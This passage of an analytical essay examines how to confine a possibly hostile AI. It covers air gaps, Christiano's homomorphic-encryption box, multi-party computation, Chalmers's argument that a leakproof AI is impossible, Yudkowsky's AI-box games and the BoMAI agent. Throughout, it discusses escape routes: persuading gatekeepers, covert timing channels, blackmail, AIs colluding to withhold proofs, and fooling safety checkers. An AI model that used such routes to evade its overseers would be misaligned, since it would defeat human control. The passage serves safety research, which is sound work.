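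An air gap removes the fastest channel, the network. A common network cable can carry a billion bits a second, roughly 100 million times as much as the power meter that takes a reading every second. Without a network, nobody can control the computer remotely, and the program cannot send messages or copy itself to another machine in the ordinary way.

A computer disconnected from all networks still has a power supply and gives off heat, sound and electromagnetic radiation. People once considered physical isolation from networks adequate, according to TechTarget's *What is air gapping?*, but researchers have since demonstrated attacks that use physical emissions. Disconnecting a computer also does not check the software and parts already in it, or the data that people later carry to it.

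A column in Communications of the ACM argues that true air gaps hardly exist in industrial control systems, because the systems need a steady supply of updates and other files. It quotes Sean McGurk, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, as saying that hundreds of assessments of private companies had never found a control network separate from the business network, and that the two had an average of 11 direct connections.

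Those companies had business reasons to connect their networks, so their record doesn't show that an air gap is impossible. The column concedes that its author's home thermostat probably has an air gap, and that the reactor controls in nuclear plants perhaps do too. The locked room is more like the thermostat, since it needs no files from outside during the day. It becomes less like the thermostat if the engineer starts bringing in updates or taking results out.

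## Running the program in encrypted form

The heat, noise and radio emissions that leave the locked room carry information about the data inside the computer. If those data looked random whichever program was running, an observer could record every emission and learn nothing useful. The engineer would then no longer need a complete list of the channels through which information can leak. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, is one way to do this.

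### Calculating with encrypted data

Ordinary encryption turns a message into a ciphertext, which looks like random digits to anyone without the secret key. A computer without the key can store the ciphertext but can't do useful calculations on the message. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that another kind of encryption might allow any calculation on encrypted data, but they could not find a secure scheme. Craig Gentry found the first one in 2009.

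*Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry's own account of the idea, compares it to a jeweller's glovebox. Alice locks gold and diamonds in a box with built-in gloves. Her workers can assemble a ring through the gloves, but only Alice can unlock the box and take the ring out. One difference matters for confinement: the workers can see the jewels, but a computer working on properly encrypted data cannot determine even which of two known messages was encrypted.

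The account includes a simple scheme that shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, Alice picks a small random number r that is even if m is 0 and odd if m is 1. She also picks a large random number q. The ciphertext is

c = r + p × q

To decrypt c, she finds how far it is from the nearest multiple of p and checks whether that distance is even or odd.

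Suppose the secret key p is 101. One encryption of 1 is 3 + 101 × 7 = 710, and one encryption of 0 is 2 + 101 × 5 = 507. A worker who doesn't know the key can add them to get 1,217, which is 5 more than a multiple of 101. Since 5 is odd, the sum decrypts to 1, which is 1 + 0. The worker can also multiply the two encryptions to get 359,970, which is 6 more than a multiple of 101 and decrypts to 0, which is 1 × 0. Real keys are far longer, since anyone could guess 101. Adding and multiplying bits is enough to build every operation a computer performs.

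The distances, which cryptographers call noise, grow with each step. If the worker multiplies 359,970 by an encryption of 1 whose r is 9, the distance should be 54. But 54 is more than half of 101, so the nearest multiple is the next one up, 47 away. Because 47 is odd, the result decrypts to 1 instead of 0.

Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, reduces the noise during the calculation. The computer holds an encrypted copy of the secret key. It uses this copy to run the decryption procedure on a noisy ciphertext under a second layer of encryption, which produces a less noisy ciphertext of the same bit without exposing the bit. In the jewellery shop analogy, the worker puts a box with worn-out gloves inside a new box that already contains the old box's key.

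Cryptographers define security with a guessing game. An attacker chooses two messages of the same length, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which it is. The encryption is secure if no feasible attack guesses correctly with probability more than negligibly above ½. Encryption must be randomized, since otherwise the attacker could encrypt both messages and see which result matches the encryption they were given.

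Gentry points out two restrictions that are a nuisance in cloud computing but useful for confinement. The computer has to process all the encrypted data, because skipping half of it would reveal that that half did not matter. The length of the output also has to be fixed in advance. The calculation is therefore a fixed list of additions and multiplications that does not depend on the data. A reader of Christiano's proposal worried that an AI might send a message through the pattern of choices its program makes as it runs. Fully homomorphic encryption hides this pattern, because the computer works through every alternative and selects the right result under encryption.

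This also works for a program that replaces itself. In the earlier notation, R is everything the enforcing layer does in a turn. If the engineer writes R as a fixed list of operations, the computer can turn an encryption of p(t) and d(t) into an encryption of p(t+1) and d(t+1). Someone watching the machine couldn't tell whether the program had replaced itself or done nothing.

### Christiano's box

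Paul Christiano published the proposal in 2010, a year after Gentry's result. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* imagines that researchers have a self-improving AI that may be very dangerous, and an automatic test that recognises a safe one. They want the self-improving AI to design a safe AI.

1. The researchers encrypt the AI's code and whatever information it needs. They keep the secret key somewhere else.
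2. A computer runs the encrypted AI for a fixed time. The AI may rewrite itself as often as it likes, and it can leave the code of a new AI in an encrypted output.
3. The researchers destroy the first AI. The computer then runs the safety test on the output, still under encryption, and the researchers decrypt one bit that gives the result.
4. If the output fails the test, they do nothing more. If it passes, the computer runs the new AI under encryption and the researchers decrypt only its message.

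Christiano also describes a more modest use. The researchers could pose a problem with exactly one correct answer that is easy to check, and decrypt the AI's answer only if it is correct. The AI could then choose only whether they get an answer.

The argument that the run itself has "no computationally detectable effect" is a proof by contradiction. Let A be the dangerous AI and B a harmless program of the same length.

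1. Suppose that some feasible test, applied to the computer's surroundings, can tell whether the computer is running A or B. The test could use a microphone, an electricity meter or next week's newspapers.
2. Someone who wants to break the encryption submits A and B as the two messages in the guessing game and receives one of them in encrypted form.
3. The attacker runs it, which doesn't require the secret key, and applies the test.
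4. The result shows which program it was, so the attacker wins the game. If the encryption is secure, this is impossible, so no such test exists.

In terms of probabilities, if "alarm" means that the test gives a positive result, then

| P(alarm given A) − P(alarm given B) | ≤ 2ε

where ε is the attacker's advantage from the guessing game.

This secures "no detection" but not the stricter "no difference" or "no dependence". It also goes a long way towards "no harm", because a disaster is easy to detect. If A made a disaster noticeably more likely than B does, someone could use the disaster to tell them apart, which "no detection" rules out. Running A is therefore about as safe as running B on the same machine, though the machine could still overheat and start a fire.

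The same reasoning protects the enforcing layer on the computer that runs the AI. The induction for self-replacing programs had to assume that no program can alter this layer. Here that follows from the security of the encryption, because if A could cause a hardware fault more often than B, the fault would reveal which program was running. The engineer therefore doesn't have to look for every flaw in the hardware, but still has to trust the equipment that encrypts the program and decrypts the result. The proof also assumes that nothing in the surroundings depends on the secret key and that nothing there, including other AIs, can break the encryption.

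### Objections to the box

In the discussion below the proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would be in a position to use the scheme as described. People would have to be able to build a hostile superintelligence, and to prove that a mind is safe even if a hostile superintelligence made it, yet be unable to build a safe AI directly. He thought this combination very unlikely. The proofs he had in mind were meant to preserve the programmers' good intentions while their AI modifies itself, and checking a finished AI from a hostile source would need much stronger proofs. Another reader compared the scheme to space suits for horses, which nobody built because by the time people could reach the moon they also had electric rovers.

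Christiano thought it just as unlikely that people could build a safe AI before a hostile one, and noted that both could be right, in which case "we are in trouble". He also argued that the AI could supply a proof along with its design, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People would still have to write a formal definition of safety, which he admitted might be as hard as the original problem. Yudkowsky's objection seems strong against the plan to obtain a safe AI this way, but it doesn't affect the container, which would work equally well for a question about chemistry.

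Several readers asked why the AI couldn't corrupt the checker. Christiano replied that the AI no longer exists when the checker starts, and that the checker receives only a fixed-length string of bits. Programmers can already prove how a simple program will behave on every such string. But a checker can run exactly as its designers intended and still apply a bad test. A test that wrongly approves one program in a trillion would hardly matter for programs written by people, but a very capable AI could search for a program that it wrongly approves.

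One reader suggested using several checkers. If two checkers each have a 50% chance of containing a flaw the AI can exploit, and the flaws are independent, there is only a 25% chance that the AI can fool both. Another reader replied that nobody could know the flaws were independent. That is fair, particularly if the same people wrote both checkers or gave both the same mistaken definition of safety.

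One reader pointed out that whoever holds the key can decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. A later critic of the scheme described how to split the key among several institutions so that a minimum number of them must agree to use it. Equipment that uses the key also gives off radiation that might reveal it. Christiano suggested doing the calculations that use the key on a quantum computer, or shredding the key so that nobody could recover it by passively collecting emissions. More simply, the engineer could encrypt the program in another town and bring only the ciphertext to the locked room. However, bootstrapping requires an encrypted copy of the key on the computer that runs the AI, and many schemes rely on the assumption that encrypting a key under itself is safe.

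One reader objected that an AI might create humanlike minds inside the box, which would die when the operator switched it off. The operator would know this might be happening and could feel blackmailed without receiving any message. Christiano answered a similar worry by saying that if an AI can manipulate people without saying anything, it can do so before anyone puts it in a box. The operator's fear would come from knowing what kind of program was in the box, which the encryption was never meant to hide from the person who loaded it.

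The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has proved any public-key encryption scheme secure. Existing proofs show only that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve some problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. A proof that didn't rely on that belief would also settle P versus NP, a major question in computer science that was still open in November 2026. So the box's security depends on nobody finding a fast way to solve the underlying problem.

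### What it costs

An August 2024 critique of cryptographic boxes accepted that they work in theory but argued that they are far too slow. It estimated that homomorphic encryption slows computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The table shows the effect on the locked room. Its first two rows use the critic's highly optimistic estimate of what special-purpose chips might eventually achieve.

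| Slowdown | One hour of computing | Ten hours of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 hours | 4 days |
| 100 times | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 times | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 114 years | 1,141 years |

The range is only a rough guide. In the critic's own example, multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds for ordinary numbers. That is billions of times slower, so an hour's computing would take around a million years. Some schemes are much faster on average because they pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and work on all of them at once, so the slowdown depends heavily on the program.

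The critic also used a formula in which the cost doubles with every additional step in the calculation. This would rule out long computations on any hardware, but it is wrong for a fully homomorphic scheme. Gentry requires that the cost be at most

S × g(λ)

where S is the number of basic operations in the program and g(λ) depends only on the level of security. A program that is twice as long takes about twice as long to run. The slowdown is a very large fixed factor, which better schemes and chips can reduce.

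Chips designed for encrypted calculations help less than their makers' comparisons may suggest. A chip that runs these calculations a thousand times faster than an ordinary processor would remove most of the slowdown for software that normally runs on ordinary processors. But large AI models normally run on graphics processors, which run them far faster than ordinary processors do. To run an encrypted model at a tenth of its usual speed or better, the chip would have to make up that difference too.

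Encryption slows a program even more if the program uses only a small part of its memory at a time, because an encrypted run has to process all of it. This adds little time for a basic neural network, which already uses all its parameters in every calculation. Many recent models save time by using only some of their parameters for each word, and encryption would remove that saving.

Encryption also greatly increases the memory needed. In the simple scheme with the odd number p, the example settings turn each bit into about ten billion bits for a security parameter of 100. Later schemes are far more compact but still take a lot of memory. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Mark Schultz-Wu explained that more elaborate lattice schemes need larger numbers and more dimensions, and mentioned papers on homomorphic encryption that use 20-gigabyte keys.

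An engineer might accept a six-week delay for a short test of a small program, but a company that has competitors and has spent billions of dollars on an AI probably wouldn't, as the critic also argued. Even a tenfold slowdown would mean buying ten times as many computers to do the same work.

### Boxes without unproved assumptions

Some encryption is secure even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In a one-time pad, Alice flips a fair coin for every bit of her message and reverses the bit if the coin lands heads. The result is equally likely to be any string of bits, whatever the message was, so it reveals nothing about the message to anyone who lacks the record of the coin flips. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy. If an AI could run under such encryption, the security of the box would no longer depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve.

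In December 2023, an AI safety enthusiast published a plan to build an encrypted box for an AI. It relied on an existing scheme for quantum computers that was supposed to combine homomorphic encryption with perfect secrecy and make programs at most three times slower. A computer would check the proof of secrecy. The enthusiast gave the finished box only about a 5% chance of holding a superintelligence that wanted to get out, because even a perfect proof would not cover leaks from the equipment. The plan gave the example of such a leak from a one-time-pad machine used in the Second World War. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope across the laboratory was picking up the machine's secret messages from its radio emissions.

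The plan instead failed because the quantum scheme lets an observer extract information about the program. The plan's author later found this flaw and in July 2026 proposed replacing the scheme with secure multi-party computation. This method, which two groups of cryptographers discovered independently in the 1980s, divides the program among at least three computers so that no single computer holds any information about it.

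To hide a number, Alice draws a random line whose height at zero is the secret and gives each computer the height at a different point. One height is consistent with every possible secret, but two heights determine the line and therefore the secret. In this example, the arithmetic is modulo 11, so numbers start again from 0 after 10.

| | Secret | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
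| First number (5 + 3x) | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Second number (4 + 6x) | 4 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum (9 + 9x) | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Each computer adds its two shares to get its share of the sum. None learns that the secrets are 5 and 4, or that the sum is 9. Multiplication is harder because the product of two lines is a curve that takes three points to determine. The computers have to exchange randomised messages to turn the curve back into a line. With addition and multiplication, they can run any program, including one that rewrites itself.

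The demonstration in July 2026 ran a pattern in the Game of Life, the grid of switching cells described earlier, at about one step a second. Without protection, the same program ran only three times faster. This slowdown is tiny compared with that of homomorphic encryption, but all three sets of shares were on one computer, which gives no protection against physical leaks. The proposal recommends keeping the real computers at least a kilometre apart, each with an air gap and a metal enclosure, and joined only by secured cables. A signal takes at least 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a program that needs a billion multiplications in sequence, which a normal processor can do in about a second, would spend almost an hour waiting for messages. Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share a wait.

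The guarantee is "no dependence" in the strict sense, but it covers only one computer at a time. Someone with enough information from two of them could reconstruct everything, and both leave faint physical traces in the same world. With five computers, the engineer can set up the shares so that any two reveal nothing and three are needed to reconstruct everything. Homomorphic encryption, by contrast, covers everything in the surroundings that is independent of the key, as long as its mathematical assumption holds. Multi-party computation replaces that assumption with trust that the computers follow the procedure, that their random numbers are really random, that nobody listens to the cables, and that the sites stay separate. Checking that the sites are separate again requires listing physical channels, although a leak from one site alone no longer reveals anything.

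### AI and hardness assumptions in 2026

Most current homomorphic schemes depend for their security on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors (LWE), according to the security company Zellic. The attacker sees many linear equations involving secret numbers, each with a small random error, and has to find the numbers. Without the errors, the attacker could solve the equations with school algebra. The problem is closely related to finding short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Structured versions, such as Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, repeat a pattern within the equations to make keys smaller and calculations faster.

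People had raised false alarms about LWE before. In April 2024, Yilei Chen published what seemed to be a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of it. Smart's *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* pointed out that homomorphic encryption depends on LWE. *The Paper*, a discussion among users of a homomorphic encryption library, concluded that the attack would threaten three of the common schemes more than a fourth, TFHE. Chen has since withdrawn the claim. There was another false alarm in August 2026, which fprox's *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* also linked to homomorphic encryption.

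The result that came out on 30 November 2026 was a real one. Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal version of its AI model Claude. As Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported, one paper describes an attack and the other three support the security of lattice encryption. The attack needs a quantum computer and works on some structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, gives its running time as roughly

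n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows far more slowly than the exponential time that people had expected. As n goes from 256 to 1,024, for example, 2ⁿ goes from 2^256 to 2^1,024, but n^(log₂ n) only goes from 2^64 to 2^100.

These figures illustrate the growth, not the number of operations the attack needs. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would currently be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two official encryption standards that use such lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack has an advantage only when n is extremely large, while the standards use values between 256 and 1,024.

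Homomorphic schemes are probably more exposed than the standards, because they need larger dimensions, and the attack improves as n grows. Aaronson (2026) initially wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In an update quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson added that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the extra resources the attack needs when k is larger. Ring-LWE has the fewest blocks, so a large k won't protect it. CIRG's assessment gives no estimate for homomorphic encryption.

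A careful engineer could use a homomorphic scheme based on unstructured LWE, though this would make the box even slower. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards Anthropic's other results as meaningful evidence for the security of these lattices. Years earlier, Aaronson had asked why the designers of the standards were willing to "dance on the ledge" to save some space in their keys, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

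Attacks that need no quantum computer have also improved a little. After OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard logic problems are, cryptographers used the result to find faster attacks on structured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with much prompting from Smart, derives one that would be faster than the usual methods only for astronomically large problems.

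A scheme can also fail while the mathematical problem it relies on stays hard. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents search for flaws in published cryptography, and confirmed that eight constructions did not do what their designers had said. Every failure was "one level above the assumption it rests on". In one case, the bit showing whether the system had accepted a message also revealed something about the noise in its decryption. Christiano's box also releases one bit, which shows whether the output passed. The systems are different, so the flaw doesn't carry over directly, but using a new key for every run would be sensible.

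On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses are mathematical, have always existed, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The weaknesses do not affect the official post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

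The statement doesn't mention homomorphic encryption or show that any homomorphic scheme fails. If anything, it is mildly reassuring about lattices, since two of those standards use the same kind of lattice problem as most homomorphic encryption. But a finding about the standards may not apply to schemes with much larger dimensions.

The main evidence for any hardness assumption is that capable people have tried for years to solve the problem and failed. Yet people missed the weaknesses described in the joint statement until AI models helped find them. An engineer who builds a box for an AI more capable than those models is relying on evidence from weaker attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, so a scheme that the strongest available AIs have attacked for a long time would deserve more confidence than one that only people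 have studied.

A broken assumption would not by itself release the AI. The program has neither the secret key nor access to the ciphertexts that represent it, so even if it found a fast attack, it could not use it to learn what the computer around it is doing. The immediate danger is that someone outside, or another AI, uses the attack to read what the program has written. This could happen years later if anyone has kept a copy of the encrypted memory, so the engineer should erase the memory after each run, even though nobody can read it at the time.

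## What observers let out

Observers can learn from a sealed computer only by reading some of its output. In Christiano's scheme the researchers decrypt one bit, and in the locked room the engineer reads a printed page at six o'clock. Chalmers argued in 2010 that this step makes a completely leakproof AI "impossible, or at least pointless".

Chalmers had started out more hopeful. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave the year before, describes a plan to evolve AI inside a virtual world that people create and monitor. (A singularity here is a runaway process in which each generation of AI creates a more intelligent one.) He presented the plan as the most plausible and the safest route to very intelligent machines. The virtual world would contain no "red pills", which let people out of a simulation in the film *The Matrix*, and nothing an AI did inside the world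 could cause a leak.

### Chalmers's argument

The 2010 argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them. At the very least, they have to observe it.
2. Anyone who observes a virtual world receives information from it, and that information affects them.
3. So a useful AI always leaks some information.
4. The people who built the virtual world can give the AI more access to the real one, for instance by connecting it to the internet. Many of its possible benefits depend on such access.
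5. An AI far more intelligent than any human would know what to tell people to make them grant it.
6. So if such an AI can communicate with people and wants to leave, it will.

Chalmers thinks that an AI that had read human texts could model its observers well enough to get them to release it, even without talking to them. He therefore adds the condition that information must not leak in either. People should not talk to the AI or tell it about themselves, and they should remove any hint that someone designed its world. But a superintelligence might find hints they had missed or, even without finding any, plan for the possibility that designers exist. Chalmers concludes that confining a superintelligence to a virtual world is almost certainly impossible.

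If nobody ever reads anything from the box, step 1 fails and the argument doesn't show that confinement is impossible, but the box is pointless. A participant in the forum thread *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever* made the same point about a computer with no outputs, sealed in lead at the bottom of the ocean. It would presumably hold an AI, but its owners might as well not make the AI at all. Another participant thought the really difficult problem was containing a powerful AI while getting anything useful out of it.

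Step 5 is the weakest. The first three steps show that some information gets out, which is enough to violate "no dependence" for the observers, but not that enough gets out to persuade anybody. A person who watches a lamp turn red or green receives information from whatever controls it, but it is hard to see how an AI could use the lamp to describe a cure for cancer. Chalmers never estimates how much an AI would have to say to persuade anyone.

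In *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers still thinks people should develop AI in virtual worlds. With systems at or somewhat above human level, he expects at least an initial period in which people can watch without giving up control. They can leave the systems isolated if they seem harmful, or allow limited communication and later wider access if they seem benign. Chalmers disagrees with Yampolskiy's view that nobody should ever release such an AI. He thinks someone will probably build an unconfined one eventually, and he would prefer the first to be benign.

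### A mind without a world

The easiest way to stop information leaking in is to give the program nothing to learn from. Francis Heylighen, who studies cybernetics, objected that a mind without a world cannot become very intelligent. As Chalmers summarises the objection, an AI needs values to keep improving, and it needs a rich environment to have those values. Without that environment, the intelligence explosion would slow down and level off.

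Chalmers answers that the objection doesn't apply to an AI in a rich environment, and that people could simulate such an environment, both physical and cultural. This is a fair answer to doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible, but it works less well if the simulated world must also be leakproof. The obvious model for a rich culture is human culture, and people are supposed to keep information about human culture out of a leakproof world.

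A detailed simulation would also need enormous computing power. Chalmers suggests a virtual world with simple physics, in which the AI's mind runs as a separate process outside the simulated space. The AI could search its virtual body and never find a brain. He thinks it would probably decide that mind and body are separate, as Descartes did.

This arrangement keeps the AI from rewriting its own code, because it cannot reach that code. Its designers would have to give it special access before it could improve itself, so they could decide when to begin. The AI might still build computers inside its simulated world and develop new AI on them, but those would run only as fast as the simulation allowed.

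The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, another of the commentators, considered what outsiders would see if intelligence exploded. In an inward explosion, the only kind possible in the locked room, the systems become faster and more intelligent on a fixed amount of hardware instead of spreading to more. Hutter expected that outsiders would soon be unable to understand what they saw. Chalmers replied that even an inward explosion would probably have external effects, though he agreed that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process.

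Part of this problem is speed. If the programs think a thousand times faster than a person, they do about six weeks of human thinking in an hour, but the engineer can slow the clock or save the records and read them later. Slowing the clock won't help if the ideas are too difficult. A reader who cannot understand the reasoning may still be able to carry out the instructions that come with it. So Hutter's point weakens the case for monitoring, but it gives no reason to think the output is safer.

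### Counting the bits in an answer

A program that outputs n bits can choose among 2ⁿ messages. Twenty runs with one yes-or-no answer each allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences of answers. The table gives other cases, including the printed page from the locked room, at 60 characters per line and eight bits per character.

| What people read | Bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 |
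| One yes-or-no answer, given at any second within ten minutes | about 10 | 1,200 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| Twenty answers of yes, no or silence | about 32 | about 3.5 billion |
| One page of forty lines | 19,200 | a number with 5,780 digits |

The timing of an answer can carry far more information than the answer itself. Christiano addressed this in a follow-up post in December 2010, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, where he imagined a hostile genie in a bottle with a filter on its messages. The filter accepts a message only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten minutes.

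How much the program chooses depends on how many answers it could give, not on how long the answer is. If only one answer can pass an automatic check, as in one version of Christiano's encrypted box, the program chooses only whether to give it, which is one bit of choice whatever the answer's length. Most questions have many correct answers, though, and the program can pick the one that suits its purposes. Christiano's example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved problem in mathematics. A valid proof could still contain a threat to the reader.

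The number of bits does limit what a program can do. Let P(E) be the probability of some event E outside the room when the program chooses the message, and let P₀(E) be its probability when someone tosses a fair coin for each bit instead. If the message is the only connection between the program and the outside, then

P(E) ≤ 2ⁿ × P₀(E)

This holds because the coins produce each message with probability 1/2ⁿ, including the one that makes E most likely. One bit can therefore at most double the chance of a disaster, compared with acting on a coin toss. Twenty bits can multiply it by about a million, so an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under random answers could have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

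The same formula explains why a short answer can be dangerous. If the engineer has asked whether it is safe to open a dam, a random answer could drown people, and a program that favors the wrong answer needs only one bit to give it. A reader of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* observed that even one bit is too much control if people need it to be a 1. One bit may also determine whether people open a wider channel. In the encrypted box, for example, a pass on the safety test leads the researchers to run a new AI and read its message.

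If the program outputs only one bit, people can consider in advance everything it might do. The engineer can write down two plans, one for "yes" and one for "no", and go ahead only if both are acceptable. Writing a separate plan for each of the million possible combinations of twenty yes-or-no answers is impractical, but a simple rule might cover them all, such as using the answers only to choose which of two harmless experiments to run first.

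Short answers can also add up to a long proof, and in the follow-up post Christiano described how to extract one with yes-or-no questions. The operator asks whether there is a proof one symbol long, then two symbols long, and so on until an AI finds one that the filter accepts. The operator then asks further questions to determine the symbols one at a time. For a proof written in 0s and 1s, this takes about two questions per symbol. A more elaborate version would need only about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion symbols, but the last answer would have to be an entire message.

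The operator uses a new AI for each question and punishes any that fails to find a proof. In theory, this produces the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so no AI gets to choose the proof. But an AI can always pretend not to have found one. Readers objected that the separate AIs might predict each other's behaviour and all withhold proofs in ways that steered the result, without communicating. Christiano first defended the scheme, then added a note to the post saying that it "doesn't work at all".

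As with covert leaks, the count covers the whole chain of programs. Erasing the computer's memory between runs does not reset the count, because the person who reads the answers remembers them.

### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky tested whether a longer conversation could persuade someone to let an AI out, playing the AI himself. In 2002 he held two text conversations, each meant to last at least two hours, with people who played gatekeepers and had said that nothing would persuade them to let an AI out. Both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

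These results refute the claim that a confident gatekeeper can always hold out against a text conversation. They provide little evidence of how often an AI would succeed. If each game had been an independent trial with the same chance of success, three wins in five would be consistent with a true chance of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers who knew that no real AI would escape if they gave in. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can study what persuaded them. An actual superintelligence might be far more persuasive than he was, as Chalmers assumes, but games between people cannot measure that.

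One critic called the setup bogus, arguing that if someone with the power to release an AI is listening to its arguments, the project has already failed. This is a good reason to have the AI's output read by someone who can't release it. Some risk would remain, because that reader could still talk to people who can.

In the discussion below *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a reader suggested having an AI write a textbook on how to build a safe AI. Several generations of researchers would then each rewrite it for the next, in the hope that any manipulation in the original would be lost along the way. Christiano replied that a text able to take over one researcher's mind could make that researcher write an equally destructive book for the next. Another reader doubted that words and diagrams, read at a normal pace, could reliably control anyone, but agreed that the textbook's methods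 for building a safe AI would be untrustworthy. The methods could contain a flaw too subtle for an engineer to notice, even one who had not been manipulated.

### An agent with no reason to leave

Chalmers's argument concerns an AI that tries to get out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes one that should have no reason to. (This is Michael Cohen, not Fred Cohen, who studied computer viruses.) The AI, called BoMAI for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, learns by reinforcement, meaning it tries to choose actions that earn high rewards. The usual worry about a very capable agent of this kind is that it could earn the most by seizing control of the rewards and getting rid of anyone who might interfere.

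BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator inside. BoMAI works in episodes of m steps. At each step it shows the operator a limited amount of text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens and sets the reward for any remaining steps to zero. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it and the door locks again.

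At step j of an episode, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise

V = E[r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m−1)]

where E means the expected value and r(j) is the reward at step j. The sum stops at the end of the current episode. BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the door opens, and by then all the rewards in the sum are fixed. Power outside the room is therefore worth nothing to it. Cohen and colleagues argue that even if it became omniscient and saw exactly how to take over, it would carry on with its task.

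However, the agent has to learn how its world works, and it could learn something false. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, all the agent's experience fits equally well with the belief that its reward is whatever the operator gives and the belief that its reward is whatever the computer's memory holds. An agent with the second belief might have a reason to influence outside events that could later change the memory.

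Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such beliefs by penalising memory use. BoMAI represents each hypothesis about the world as a program. A hypothesis that needs up to ℓ cells of memory during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is a half, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A hypothesis that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens. Memory is unlimited between episodes, so the second kind of hypothesis can compute what happened outside once the episode is over.

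They call a hypothesis benign if, roughly, the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on anything outside that the agent caused during that episode. Their safety theorem is a statement about a limit:

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign hypothesis) = 1

It depends on these assumptions.

- The true description of the world is among the hypotheses that BoMAI considers.
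- Any hypothesis that is not benign but predicts accurately enough needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

BoMAI can be safe and still be useful. Cohen and colleagues also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, provided that the mentor's way of choosing actions is among the possibilities it considers. The mentor takes over for some whole episodes, with a probability that depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn and that falls towards zero.

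The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes before the agent becomes safe, and an agent that is safe from its millionth episode onwards may do harm in its tenth. Cohen and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that BoMAI will learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, especially if the mentor demonstrates that opening the door ends the reward.

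BoMAI's designers call it "wildly intractable". To ensure the truth is among its hypotheses, it has to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. Among the better-scoring agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment, but this is very different from comparing hypotheses about the whole world.

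BoMAI's answers may also be wrong. It earns its reward by convincing the operator, so correctness counts only as far as the operator can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this a dangerous failure, because people can experiment until the answers improve, for example by asking BoMAI for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in another. This seems too relaxed, because if the operator leaves with a convincing but faulty design for a medicine, patients may take it before anyone finds the fault, even though the agent never intended to harm them.

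Cohen and colleagues worry more about blackmail. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat, since it doesn't care what happens outside. They answer that BoMAI could carry out a threat only through the operator, who could prevent it by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works if the operator does nothing, but less well if the operator has to go on with ordinary life and doesn't know which action would cause the damage.

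The guarantee also depends on the agent's program staying the same. If BoMAI could choose the program that runs in the next episode, it would have no reason to prefer a successor that shared its short horizon, because nothing in that episode counts towards its current reward. In the locked room, the enforcing layer would have to reinstall BoMAI before each episode, which would rule out self-replacement.

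### Influence without a message

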